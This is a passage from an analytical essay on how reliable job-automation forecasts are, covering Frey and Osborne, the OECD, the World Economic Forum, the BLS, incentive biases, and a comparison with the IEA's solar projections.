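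In *Agents, Robots, and Us* (2025), McKinsey estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US working hours. This is lower than its 2023 estimate of 60–70%, although AI had improved considerably in between. The 2025 estimate covers only the US, while the 2023 one covered the world economy, so the fall isn't evidence that McKinsey had become more sceptical, and readers can't use the two figures to measure AI's progress.

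### What happened to the jobs at risk

The OECD is one of the few publishers of such figures to have checked its own ratings. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) follows 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the half of occupations rated at higher risk and 18% in the other half. The OECD concluded that its estimates had been good predictors of employment growth.

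They did predict the ranking fairly well. Six occupations shrank, and five of those were in the riskier half. If risk were unrelated to growth, at least five of the six would fall in the riskier half about 9% of the time. But there were big exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk rating, with half of their jobs at high risk, yet they were the second-fastest-growing occupation.

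The averages give a small occupation as much weight as a large one. Without information technology professionals, whose employment grew by 51%, the safer half would have grown by about 16%, and the gap with the riskier half would still be wide. A more serious problem is that the OECD didn't compare its ratings with a naive baseline, such as extending past trends, which might have produced a similar ranking.

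The automation-risk ratings didn't predict which countries would have faster employment growth. Slovakia had the highest share of jobs at risk and Norway the lowest, yet employment grew faster in Slovakia. Countries that added more robots didn't have slower job growth either. The OECD suggests that automation may raise productivity and lower prices, so that customers buy more and companies need more workers. That could explain why a country with many jobs at risk doesn't lose employment overall, though the OECD calls the evidence only suggestive.

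Coelli and Borland did use a baseline when they tested Frey and Osborne's scores. They compared the scores of 701 US occupations with employment growth from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scores predicted growth somewhat better when the full range was used. Employment in an occupation with a score of 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less, on average, than in one with a score of zero, a statistically significant difference.

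Their baseline was a method economists had used since 2003, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are mainly manual or mental. Routine mental jobs, such as clerical work and sales, grew by about 1% in those five years, while the other three groups grew by 11% or 12%.

| What Coelli and Borland used to predict growth | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's scores | 2.4% |
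| Four routine and non-routine groups | 8.2% |
| Both | 8.4% |

Once an occupation's place in the four groups is known, the scores add almost nothing. The two methods overlap heavily, since 81% of routine mental jobs are at high risk on Frey and Osborne's scale, compared with 12% of non-routine mental jobs. This may also explain why Atalay found that the same scores improved the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, as they may have helped mainly by identifying routine work, which the four groups would also have done. Handel found in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work* that the Bureau's projections also predicted changes in the size of Frey and Osborne's risk groups better than the risk scores did.

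Neither test is conclusive. Five to seven years is a short time for companies to adopt technology that barely existed at the start, and both periods ended before the current generation of AI arrived. Even a perfect risk score would explain only some of the differences in job growth, because occupations also grow and shrink for other reasons. Coelli and Borland allow for this by testing only whether the scores help predict growth, not whether high-risk jobs disappeared.

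### Can anything count against such an estimate?

Defenders of these figures usually say that they measure technical potential and are not forecasts. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Arntz and colleagues warned against reading their 9% as expected job losses. Companies adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

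This defence is a fair reply to the complaint that 47% of American jobs haven't disappeared, but it's a less convincing description of what Frey and Osborne wrote. They also called occupations with high scores "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", which sounds like a forecast. The defence fits McKinsey's dates even less well, because McKinsey allowed for the cost of the technology and the time companies would need to adopt it.

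If we accept the defence completely, a high score can never be proved wrong. Frey and Osborne's 94% for accountants would look right if machines replaced them all by 2050, and if that hadn't happened, a defender could still say it might by 2060. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can judge whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it, "at some indeterminate point in the future".

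The expert labels are easier to check, because the experts answered a question about equipment that existed in 2013. An engineer could have taken each of the 37 occupations they called automatable, listed its tasks and looked for a machine that could do each one. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a rough check of this kind for groundskeepers, whom the classifier had scored at 95%. He asked how many robots were doing such jobs and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and his answer to both, which Handel quotes, was zero. Frey and Osborne had assumed that enough data would be available, but missing data wouldn't explain the absence of a robot that can work in a garden.

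Adding a date also makes an estimate easier to score. Stephany and Lorenz asked their experts in the winter of 2017–18 whether machines would take over a significant part of each occupation's typical tasks within ten years. About 90% said yes for call-centre clerks, 79% for heavy truck drivers, just over a third for software developers and 7% for musicians. "Significant" is vague, but a scorer could ask a similar panel in early 2028 whether this had happened and compare the answers.

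An estimate of technical potential can also be too low. A prediction that machines won't be able to do something for 20 years is wrong if even one machine does it sooner.

### The tasks once judged safe

Frey and Osborne did claim that computers were unlikely to replace people within a decade or two in work that needs creativity, social intelligence, or complex perception and handling of objects. They gave mathematicians an automation-risk score of 4.7%, software application developers 4.2%, and writers 3.8%.

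By late 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and were writing most of the code at leading AI companies. They also produce prose, pictures and music on request. Frey and Osborne rated mathematicians as safe partly because mathematicians develop new mathematical principles, and AI systems now do some of that work. Frey and Osborne's claim about creative tasks was therefore wrong well before the end of the second decade.

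Frey and Osborne mistakenly thought the main obstacle to creative machines was that people would have to define what makes an idea good clearly enough to program it. Today's systems instead learn this from huge numbers of examples and from feedback. On social intelligence, Frey and Osborne pointed out that chatbots kept failing to pass for human in an annual text-only contest. Language models can now do so, though comforting a patient or negotiating a contract takes more than that.

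Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" was more accurate about programming in its text than in its scores. The text said that algorithms might learn to write programs from large databases of code, and that much of software engineers' work might soon be automatable. The paper's classifier still gave application developers a 4.2% probability of automation, presumably because their work scores high on originality.

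Frey and Osborne's argument about manual work has also held up better than their scores. They expected robots to have trouble with irregular objects and cluttered places for another decade or two, and people still do most roofing, restaurant cooking and manicures. Yet roofers, restaurant cooks and manicurists have automation risk scores of 90%, 96% and 95%. Coelli and Borland found that occupations requiring more dexterity tended to get higher risk scores, the opposite of what the argument implies, and suspect that the expert labels were the cause.

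The low scores for mathematicians and developers were wrong about what machines would be able to do, but they may still turn out to be right about employment. The scores estimated whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks, and a mathematician may also teach, supervise students and decide which problems are worth solving. The Bureau still expects computer and mathematical employment to grow.

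Frey and Osborne's scores were poor guidance for someone choosing a career. The Bureau's list of 18 exposed occupations includes paralegals, who scored 94%, and graphic designers, who scored 8%. A student who used the scores in 2013 to choose design over paralegal work would still have entered an exposed occupation.

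## Do incentives and shared sources bias the reports?

The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. But a forecaster may also publish a number other than her best estimate because it helps her reputation, her publicity or her employer's business. Economists have worked out how this can happen and have looked for it in forecasts of growth, housing and exchange rates. The publishers of the job reports have easily documented interests, but there is little evidence that these have changed the figures.

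### Why a forecaster might copy others

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may rationally copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. In their model, capable managers tend to see the same evidence and incapable ones see unrelated noise, so a manager who disagrees with the others looks less capable. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding* that managers who all make the same mistake "share the blame".

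The same could happen with job forecasts. Suppose one institution forecasts a small fall in clerical jobs, and a second has evidence of a large one. If the second publishes its evidence and is wrong, it is wrong alone, but if it copies the first and both are wrong, readers may decide that nobody could have known. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in this model may copy each other even if capable managers don't tend to see the same evidence.

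A forecaster may move her forecast toward what the public expects even when she has no rival to copy. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study a forecaster who has her own evidence as well as information her readers share. Suppose the public expects office jobs to fall by 4%, her own research points to 20%, and she trusts the two equally. Her best estimate is 12%. If she publishes 12%, readers who think she is honest can work out that her research pointed to 20%, and they will judge her by how close 20% is to the outcome. She expects the outcome to be 12%, so she would look better informed if readers thought her research had pointed to 12%. She therefore publishes 8%, halfway between 4% and 12%.

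This only works while readers trust her. Once they expect her to shade her forecasts, they discount them. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that she can then credibly tell readers whether her evidence is above or below the public expectation, but not by how much. Her forecasts no longer lean towards the public view, but they contain less information than an honest forecaster's would.

### Why a forecaster might exaggerate

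A forecaster can also earn a lot by being the only one who is right. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum describe newspapers and newsletters that honour the year's most accurate forecaster with an article or a dinner but have little reason to name the worst. In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for publicity, and all those who predict the exact outcome share the publicity.

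Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that growth has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If they care only about accuracy, they all publish 2%. If they care only about publicity, 60 of them publish 2%, 20 publish 1% and 20 publish 3%. Each then has the same expected share of the publicity for being right, because 60% divided by 60 people equals 20% divided by 20. Readers would think the forecasters disagreed, even though they all held the same view. The average forecast would still be 2%, so this exaggeration misleads someone who reads one forecast more than someone who averages them all.

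Laster and colleagues compared the model with 1,197 forecasts of US growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who need publicity most, differed from the consensus (the average forecast) by 0.82 percentage points on average. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mainly advise their own managers, differed by 0.37 points. This fits the model, but independent forecasters may also have had fewer resources and made more honest errors. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period.

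Concern for reputation can move a forecast towards the common view, while competition for attention can move it away. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives in one model. In it, forecasters are too cautious if they care more about reputation and exaggerate if they care more about winning. They forecast honestly only in the "knife-edge case" where the two motives happen to balance.

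In Laster and colleagues' model, forecasters get publicity only if they turn out to be right, but publishers of job reports get it when the report comes out. The World Economic Forum got its headlines about 5 million lost jobs in January 2016, almost five years before anyone could check the figure. Such publishers have a stronger reason to exaggerate than the forecasters in the model, because they get attention whether or not they are right.

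### Official caution

A statistical agency gains less from a striking number and may lose more from one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics writes that it generally adjusts its projections for new technology "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change". The Bureau says its usual assumption of steady technical progress has generally worked well, partly because employers take time to learn how to use new technology. But it concedes that AI could make progress faster than before.

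This rule can bias the projections even if the Bureau applies it honestly. Suppose an occupation has a 60% chance of growing by 5% and a 40% chance of shrinking by 30% because of AI. The evidence for the decline isn't convincing, so a cautious agency projects growth of 5%. The expected change is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 30, or a fall of 9%. Across many such occupations of equal size, the agency would be right about most of them and still project far too many jobs in total. The projections would suit a student who wants the most likely outcome for one career, but not a finance ministry estimating income tax revenue.

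An agency might also lean one way because one kind of mistake costs it more. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, gives a standard formula for a forecaster who finds it much worse to predict too little than too much:

published forecast = expected outcome + ½ × φ × variance

Here φ measures how much more the forecaster fears one kind of error than the other. Suppose an agency expects an occupation to shrink by 12%, but fears angering employers and colleges if it warns people away from a job that then thrives. If φ is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 10 points, the variance is 100 and the agency publishes a fall of 10%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the variance is 400 and it publishes a fall of only 4%. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the gap between the fall the agency expects and the one it publishes, so an agency that behaved like this would shade its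 figures most for a technology as uncertain as AI.

Nothing shows that the Bureau's staff think this way, and the Bureau's mixed record on occupations that technology was supposed to replace doesn't settle the question.

### A test for herding

Researchers can't see a forecaster's private estimate, but they can look for traces of shading in her errors. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced the usual test, originally for financial analysts. Suppose the consensus is 2% and a forecaster privately expects 4%. If she publishes 4%, the outcome should be below her forecast about half the time. If she herds and publishes 3%, it will be below her forecast less than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes 5%, it will be below her forecast more than half the time. The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the consensus. The test averages the two frequencies:

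S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that are too high + share of forecasts below the consensus that are too low)

An S of 0.5 means no bias, a lower S means herding, and a higher S means exaggeration. For example, if ten forecasts are above the consensus and ten are below it, and four of the higher ones turn out too high and three of the lower ones too low, S is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3), or 0.35, which points to herding.

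Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. In an unexpected boom, perhaps only 20% of the high forecasts are too high but 80% of the low ones are too low, so S is still one half.

Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012) applied the test to more than 20,000 forecasts of how many homes builders would start, in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*. Among current-year forecasts for the US, 1,537 of the 3,077 above the consensus were too high (50%), and 2,130 of the 3,038 below it were too low (70%), so S is 0.60.

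| Country | S, forecasts for the current year | S, forecasts for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Japan | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| United States | 0.60 | 0.58 |

All six figures point to exaggeration. In Canada and the US, the forecasters who exaggerated most also made the largest errors.

Studies of other economic forecasters found similar results. *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?* (Clements, 2015) found that forecasters exaggerated their differences on US growth and inflation, except shortly before the outcome, when they tended to herd. *Herding in the foreign exchange market* (Allayioti and Garratt) used currency forecasts made up to 2024, and about 77% of its results for individual forecasters were above one half.

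Clements's later paper explains how random errors could produce these results, which look like strong evidence that forecasters exaggerate to stand out. Suppose a forecaster has no private evidence and no wish to stand out, but a spreadsheet error turns her honest 2% into 3%. Her forecast is now above the consensus and will probably be too high. If enough forecasters make random errors like this, S rises above one half without anyone exaggerating on purpose.

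Random errors can also look like herding in a different test, which checks whether forecasters later move back towards the consensus, because a forecaster who corrects a spreadsheet mistake does the same. Allayioti and Garratt got contradictory results of this kind. Using a test based on revisions, they found signs of herding in 86% of cases when they assumed that forecasters knew the current consensus, but in only 44% when they assumed that forecasters knew just an older one. They conclude that currency forecasters differ mostly because of noise and genuine differences of opinion.

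There are far too few job reports for this test. In the example with 20 forecasts, the standard error of S is about 0.11, so a result of 0.35 could easily be due to chance. A scorer would need about 100 independent forecasts to distinguish an S of 0.6 from 0.5. Four institutions that each published one forecast a year would take 25 years to produce that many.

To herd towards a consensus, institutions would also have to forecast the same quantity. But the OECD's estimate that 14% of jobs are at high risk can't be compared with the World Economic Forum's forecast of a net gain of 78 million jobs.

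### What the publishers have to gain

The World Economic Forum conducted its 2016 survey through its own membership, with "particular support" from Adecco, ManpowerGroup and Mercer. Adecco and ManpowerGroup supply staff to companies, and Mercer advises companies on managing their workforces. Jeffrey Joerres, ManpowerGroup's executive chairman emeritus, chaired one of the two expert councils that helped shape the research, and another ManpowerGroup executive was vice-chair of the second. The Forum disclosed all this in the report.

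These companies may get more business when employers expect upheaval and skill shortages. The preface warned of both, called retraining critical, and recommended better planning data "such as those in this Report". Such an interest could affect the result without any dishonesty, through the choice of questions or companies to invite.

But the 2016 headline doesn't fit the sponsors' interests especially well. A staffing company gains when people change jobs and has little to gain from there being fewer jobs. If its influence distorted the report, the distortion should be clearest in the figures for skills, turnover and recruitment problems. Nobody has measured how much of a job's skills changed, so a scorer can't check the skills figures for bias.

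Employers also overestimate change when the organization surveying them has nothing to sell them. The New York Fed doesn't supply temporary staff, yet its respondents expected far more AI layoffs than they later reported. The Forum's overestimates of automation could therefore come from the same honest error. The Forum also admitted in 2023 that automation had fallen short of employers' forecasts, which a publisher determined to alarm readers probably wouldn't have done.

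The Forum could partly answer the question by reporting answers separately for companies its sponsors recruited and similar companies they didn't. If the recruited companies expected more upheaval than others in the same industry and country, that would be evidence that the sponsorship had affected the sample.

Consultancies have a more direct interest, because they sell advice on the change they forecast. A chief executive who reads that machines could do half of her company's work may well hire a consultancy to identify that work. Not all of McKinsey's figures are alarming, though. In 2017 it wrote that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations, while Frey and Osborne, two academics at Oxford, had estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is only weak evidence against bias at McKinsey.

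Research on other forecasters gives some reason to suspect bias. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the economist Ito, who found that exchange rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. They found almost no such bias in the growth forecasts they studied. A forecaster's industry explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it.

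Laster and colleagues warn that their test may have missed such a bias, because their groups of firms didn't clearly differ in how much they gained from economic growth. Ito's importers and exporters had a clear stake in the exchange rate. A consultancy that sells automation projects is more like those exporters, so Ito's result is probably the better guide. But readers can't use it to work out whether to lower a consultancy's estimate, or by how much.

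### Several reports, fewer sources

Readers often trust a claim more when several institutions agree on it. They should do so only if the institutions reached it separately. If five estimates have equally large errors and the errors are independent, their average is as informative as five sources. In general, the number of independent sources that n estimates are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

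where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.6, that is 5 ÷ 3.4, or about one and a half sources.

US job projections may be an extreme case of shared sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in April 2026 that it couldn't compare its occupational projections with similar ones, because none exist "which are not in some way derived from BLS projections". A careers website whose projection for nurses matches the Bureau's therefore probably adds no evidence. Even the World Economic Forum used US growth projections to help calibrate its 2016 survey results.

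Several of the estimates also rely on the same description of what people do at work. Frey and Osborne took theirs from the US database O*NET, as did the OECD's newer work on skills and abilities. The World Economic Forum used a simplified version of O*NET to classify jobs in 2016. The OECD's earlier estimates of 9% and 14% used its own survey of workers, but they depended on O*NET indirectly, through Frey and Osborne's ratings of occupations. If O*NET leaves out something that paralegals do, every estimate that relies on its list of tasks will leave it out too.

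The Bureau of Labor Statistics' AI exposure categories, from August 2026, look like an attempt to solve this problem by pooling evidence. They combine measures by Felten, Raj and Seamans, by Eloundou and colleagues, by Eisfeldt and colleagues, by Anthropic, and by Microsoft. All five measures use O*NET, and three of them are more closely connected.

| Measure | What it is based on | Connection to Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings |
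|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Survey answers on whether ten uses of AI relate to the abilities a job requires | None listed |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings by people and by GPT-4 of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes | These are the ratings |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Ratings of tasks by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Same method, new ratings |
| Anthropic | Work tasks for which people use Claude | Counts a task only if the 2023 ratings say AI could speed it up |
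| Microsoft | Work activities for which people use Copilot | None listed |

To combine the measures, the Bureau takes the median of an occupation's first three ranks as its theoretical exposure and the median of the last two as its observed exposure.

The median of three measures protects against one outlier, but not against two measures that share a mistake. Suppose Eloundou and colleagues rank an occupation above 90% of others, Eisfeldt and colleagues rank it above 88%, and Felten and colleagues rank it above only 40%. The median is 88%. If the two high ranks come from a flaw in their shared method, the measure without that flaw has almost no influence.

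The Anthropic measure can repeat an error from the 2023 ratings while seeming to be separate evidence. If a task was rated in 2023 as one AI can't speed up, Anthropic's measure leaves it out, even if thousands of people now use Claude for it. The occupation then looks less exposed both in theory and in practice. This matters more as AI improves, because all three theoretical measures are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023. Most of the five also leave out image and video generation, which might make graphic designers look safer than they are.

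Some of the agreement between the measures arises because the Bureau filled in missing ranks. The five measures should give 4,155 ranks for 831 occupations, but 211 were missing, so the Bureau predicted them from the other measures and the occupation's broad group. A predicted rank will usually agree with the ranks used to predict it. This affects only 75 occupations.

Anthropic and Microsoft also sell the AI whose use they measure. But the Bureau uses only the occupations' ranks, so exaggerating AI's usefulness equally for every occupation would not change them. The mix of customers is a bigger concern. If programmers adopted Claude early, programming will rank high partly for that reason. The Bureau warns that these measures may overrepresent early adopters.

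Forecasters can also lose independence by reading each other. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* examines online forecasts for 1,317 company earnings announcements. People who looked at earlier forecasts made better forecasts, but the average forecast became less accurate because they gave too little weight to what they alone knew. An institution that checks its draft against other institutions' reports may likewise improve its own forecast but leave readers with less information overall.

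### The claim about 65% of schoolchildren

On the first page of the 2016 edition's introduction, the World Economic Forum wrote that "by one popular estimate" 65% of children then entering primary school would end up in completely new types of job. This is one of the edition's best-known numbers, but it didn't come from the survey. The survey asked executives which new occupations they expected by 2020, when these children would be about ten.

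The American scholar Cathy Davidson had already applied the figure, in a 2011 book, to children who started school five years earlier than those the Forum described. Because the percentage stayed the same for a different group of children, it looks more like a slogan than an updated estimate.

The Forum's later forecasts don't support it either. In 2025 the Forum expected employers to create 170 million new jobs in five years, equal to about 14% of the jobs it covered. Many of the new jobs are in old occupations, including 35 million for farmworkers.

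The claim is also nearly impossible to score. Children who started school in 2016 will begin to leave it around 2028 and may work into the 2070s, and the word "ultimately" covers that whole period. A scorer would also have to decide what counts as completely new. Data scientists now have their own official category in the US, but many do work that a statistician from 1990 would recognise.

Citing the Forum for the 65% figure gives it the authority of a survey of 371 large companies, but the Forum didn't ask those companies about it. Ten articles that cite the Forum this way are all repeating one unsourced-sounding phrase, and counting them as ten confirmations is the mistake that the formula for shared errors is meant to prevent.

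## How far can such reports be relied on to anticipate transformative AI?

Transformative AI would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The publishers of the job reports don't try to predict whether or when it will arrive, and the methods of one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, would probably fail if it did. The Bureau writes in the technical note to its August 2026 projections that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past. It doesn't expect the past relationships behind its projections to hold through such a change.

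### What a normal-progress projection can tell a reader

Even if the Bureau assumed a boom in productivity, its projection of total employment might not change. Suppose 100 workers would normally produce 100 units in 2035, and AI lets each produce 50% more. Because the Bureau's model assumes full employment, output rises to 150 units and all 100 people still have jobs. The mix of jobs would change only if AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others. The Bureau writes that it has no data on such differences, so it assumes productivity will grow at its historical pace.

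This matters to anyone who uses the projections to judge whether a break is coming, meaning a change much faster than any in the data. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a break is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no break is coming. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a break by 2035, then learns that the Bureau projects 3.5% growth in employment. The Bureau would have published about the same total in either case, so the ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 20%.

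Now suppose she consults a panel of experts who would raise the alarm 60% of the time if a break were coming and 15% of the time if it weren't. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her probability from 20% to 50%. If the panel doesn't raise the alarm, the ratio is 0.40/0.85 and her probability falls to about 11%. Either result is informative even though the panel is often wrong.

The Bureau's projections for particular occupations are slightly more useful to her than the total, because its economists do adjust them for new technology. Suppose the Bureau was 50% likely to make its latest cut to projected growth in computer jobs if a break was coming, and 40% likely if not. The cut would then raise her probability of a break from 20% to 24%.

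The World Economic Forum's respondents, unlike the Bureau's model, can predict a break from past trends. But the Forum publishes averages, which can hide such predictions. If one executive in ten expects to halve her staff and the other nine expect to add 5%, the average is a fall of 0.5%. Ten executives who all expected almost no change could produce the same average.

### False alarms and missing breaks

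Forecasts of fast displacement have a poor record, which may lead readers to discount new ones. Machines took over tasks more slowly than employers expected, and New York service firms later reported far fewer AI layoffs than they had expected. The mass displacement that forecasters have warned of since 2013 has not happened so far.

The discount should apply mainly to claims about how fast technology changes employment. Forecasters have made different mistakes about the technology itself. Frey and Osborne thought creative and intellectual work was safe from computers, and employers have recently underestimated their own use of AI.

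A period without a break is also only limited evidence that breaks are rare. The Bureau's evaluated projections cover 22 years, from 2002 to 2024. If the chance of a break had been 1% a year, the chance of having none in that period would have been 80%. At 3% a year, it would have been 51%, and at 10% a year, 10%. The record is therefore good evidence against frequent breaks, but it hardly distinguishes 1% a year from 3%. A reader who first thought those two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 61%.

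This calculation also assumes the chance is the same every year. If the chance depends on what AI can do, the years before about 2020 contain very little information about the 2030s.

The other lesson people draw from the record is that methods built for gradual change will miss a fast one. The job reports can't be used to test this, because total employment hasn't changed quickly in the periods they cover. Energy forecasters have dealt with a fast change in solar power.

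### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its main scenario has usually assumed that governments keep their current policies and cautiously carry out the ones they have announced. Like the Bureau, the IEA denies that it is forecasting. It told the German broadcaster DW that critics who treat the scenarios as forecasts have "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook".

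The table compares several editions with what happened. A gigawatt (GW) measures how much power panels can produce at once, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the electricity they generate over time.

| Edition | Projection | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW added in 2015 | about 50 GW |
| 2011 | 740 TWh generated in 2035 | about 2,800 TWh in 2025 |
| 2012 | just over 600 GW installed by 2035 | nearly 3,000 GW by the end of 2025 |
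| 2015 | 1,405 GW installed by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2018 | additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW added in 2025 |
| 2024 | over 16,000 GW installed by 2050 | not yet due |

The figures for the earliest editions come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace's *Unearthed*. Those for 2011 and 2018 come from pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the 2012 capacity figure is also from pv magazine. Those for 2015 and 2024 come from Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024). For 2025, the actual additions come from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and total capacity comes from IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026). IEA PVPS, a research programme linked to the agency, puts the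 2025 additions at 698 GW instead of 605 GW. The 93 GW difference is more than all the solar capacity added in 2015, but the projections were far too low by either count.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012* projected a 26-fold increase in solar generation between 2010 and 2035. By 2025, generation had increased nearly 90-fold.

The IEA's solar projections stayed too low even though it updated them every year. Koomey explains why in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each edition started from the latest, higher level of annual installations but again assumed that installations would stay roughly flat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes new projections every year, which is how it responds to uncertainty about AI. Annual updates won't protect it from the same mistake if it changes only the starting level.

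Koomey also found an inconsistency in the scenarios. The cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubles. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years to the roughly 400 GW that existed in 2017 would multiply capacity by six, or about 2.6 doublings, so costs would fall by around half. Yet in the IEA's main scenario, annual installations don't rise as costs fall. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model treats policy as the main driver of growth, or contains arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid can take.

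The IEA had considered faster growth and rejected it. After the 2018 edition, it noted in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* that annual solar additions had grown by 27% a year for five years, reaching 97 GW in 2017. Continuing at that pace would mean adding more than 2,100 GW a year by 2030. The IEA thought this would far outpace governments' targets, because the targets of the US, the EU, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. It added that annual wind installations had fallen from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017, although wind power was getting cheaper.

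These were sensible arguments, and a scorer can now compare them with the trend the IEA rejected.

| Method, starting from 97 GW in 2017 | Additions implied for 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| IEA's 2018 scenario, in a straight line to 2035 | 94 GW | −511 GW |
| No change | 97 GW | −508 GW |
| Growth of 27% a year | 656 GW | +51 GW |

The IEA's skill score is about zero against "no change" and about −9 against the trend. The trend's accuracy was partly luck, because it also implied about 200 GW of solar in 2020. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*, the world added 280 GW of renewable power that year, much of it wind, so the trend was probably well above actual solar additions in 2020 and matched them again later.

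Extending a trend can also fail badly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing by 42.5% a year. The calculation was meant as an illustration rather than a prediction. In 2025, solar produced just over 8% of the world's electricity. Electricity is about a fifth of final energy use, so solar's share of energy was closer to 2%.

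The IEA's newest solar forecast may prove more accurate than its earlier ones. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports a forecast of 3,600 GW over 2026–2031, an average of 600 GW a year, which is almost exactly the 2025 level. The IEA again appears to be forecasting flat annual additions, but this time growth may really have paused. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports a fall in renewable additions this year. The IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* reports that the agency had already lowered its outlook slightly in 2025, mainly because of policy changes.

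Other forecasters made similar errors. In 2006 the US Energy Information Administration forecast that the US would have about 0.8 GW of solar capacity by 2016, and the actual figure was 46 times that, according to Inside Climate News' *Solar Energy Boom Sets New Records, Shattering Expectations*. The problem persists in climate modelling. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that 85% of the scenarios it examined from the UN climate panel's database have solar costs above its own median forecast, though its wind forecasts agree well with the scenarios.

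The solar case supports the worry about cautious methods, but it is limited evidence. People remember it because the miss was so large, and forecasters who expected fast growth from every promising technology would often have been wrong. In 2012, for example, the IEA wrote of a "golden age of gas", which high gas prices cut short. The solar case therefore shows how cautious methods perform when growth is fast, but it can't be used to estimate how often that will happen.

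Solar growth also continued a decades-long exponential trend that the IEA could see in its own data. A sudden change in employment caused by AI would be harder to foresee, because there is no past trend of AI-driven job losses to extend. Forecasters can extend the trend in AI capability, but they then have to guess how that trend will affect jobs.

The rest of the IEA's record is somewhat reassuring for the Bureau. Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland studied every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and reported in a column for pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, even though those for solar power were far too low. Solar power replaced other sources of electricity without much changing the demand for energy. If AI mostly moves people between occupations, the Bureau could likewise be wrong about many occupations and roughly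 right about total employment. The total would be wrong too if AI reduces the overall need for human work.

### Long-range technology forecasts

Some people have predicted technology well decades ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020, taken from books, articles and reports of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit to forecasts that were partly right. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

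Other studies are much less encouraging. Kott and Perconti cite work by Fye and colleagues, who found that 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead did.

The two studies define success differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, here between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Forecasters seem to be better at foreseeing what will exist than when it will appear, and a government preparing for transformative AI needs to know both.

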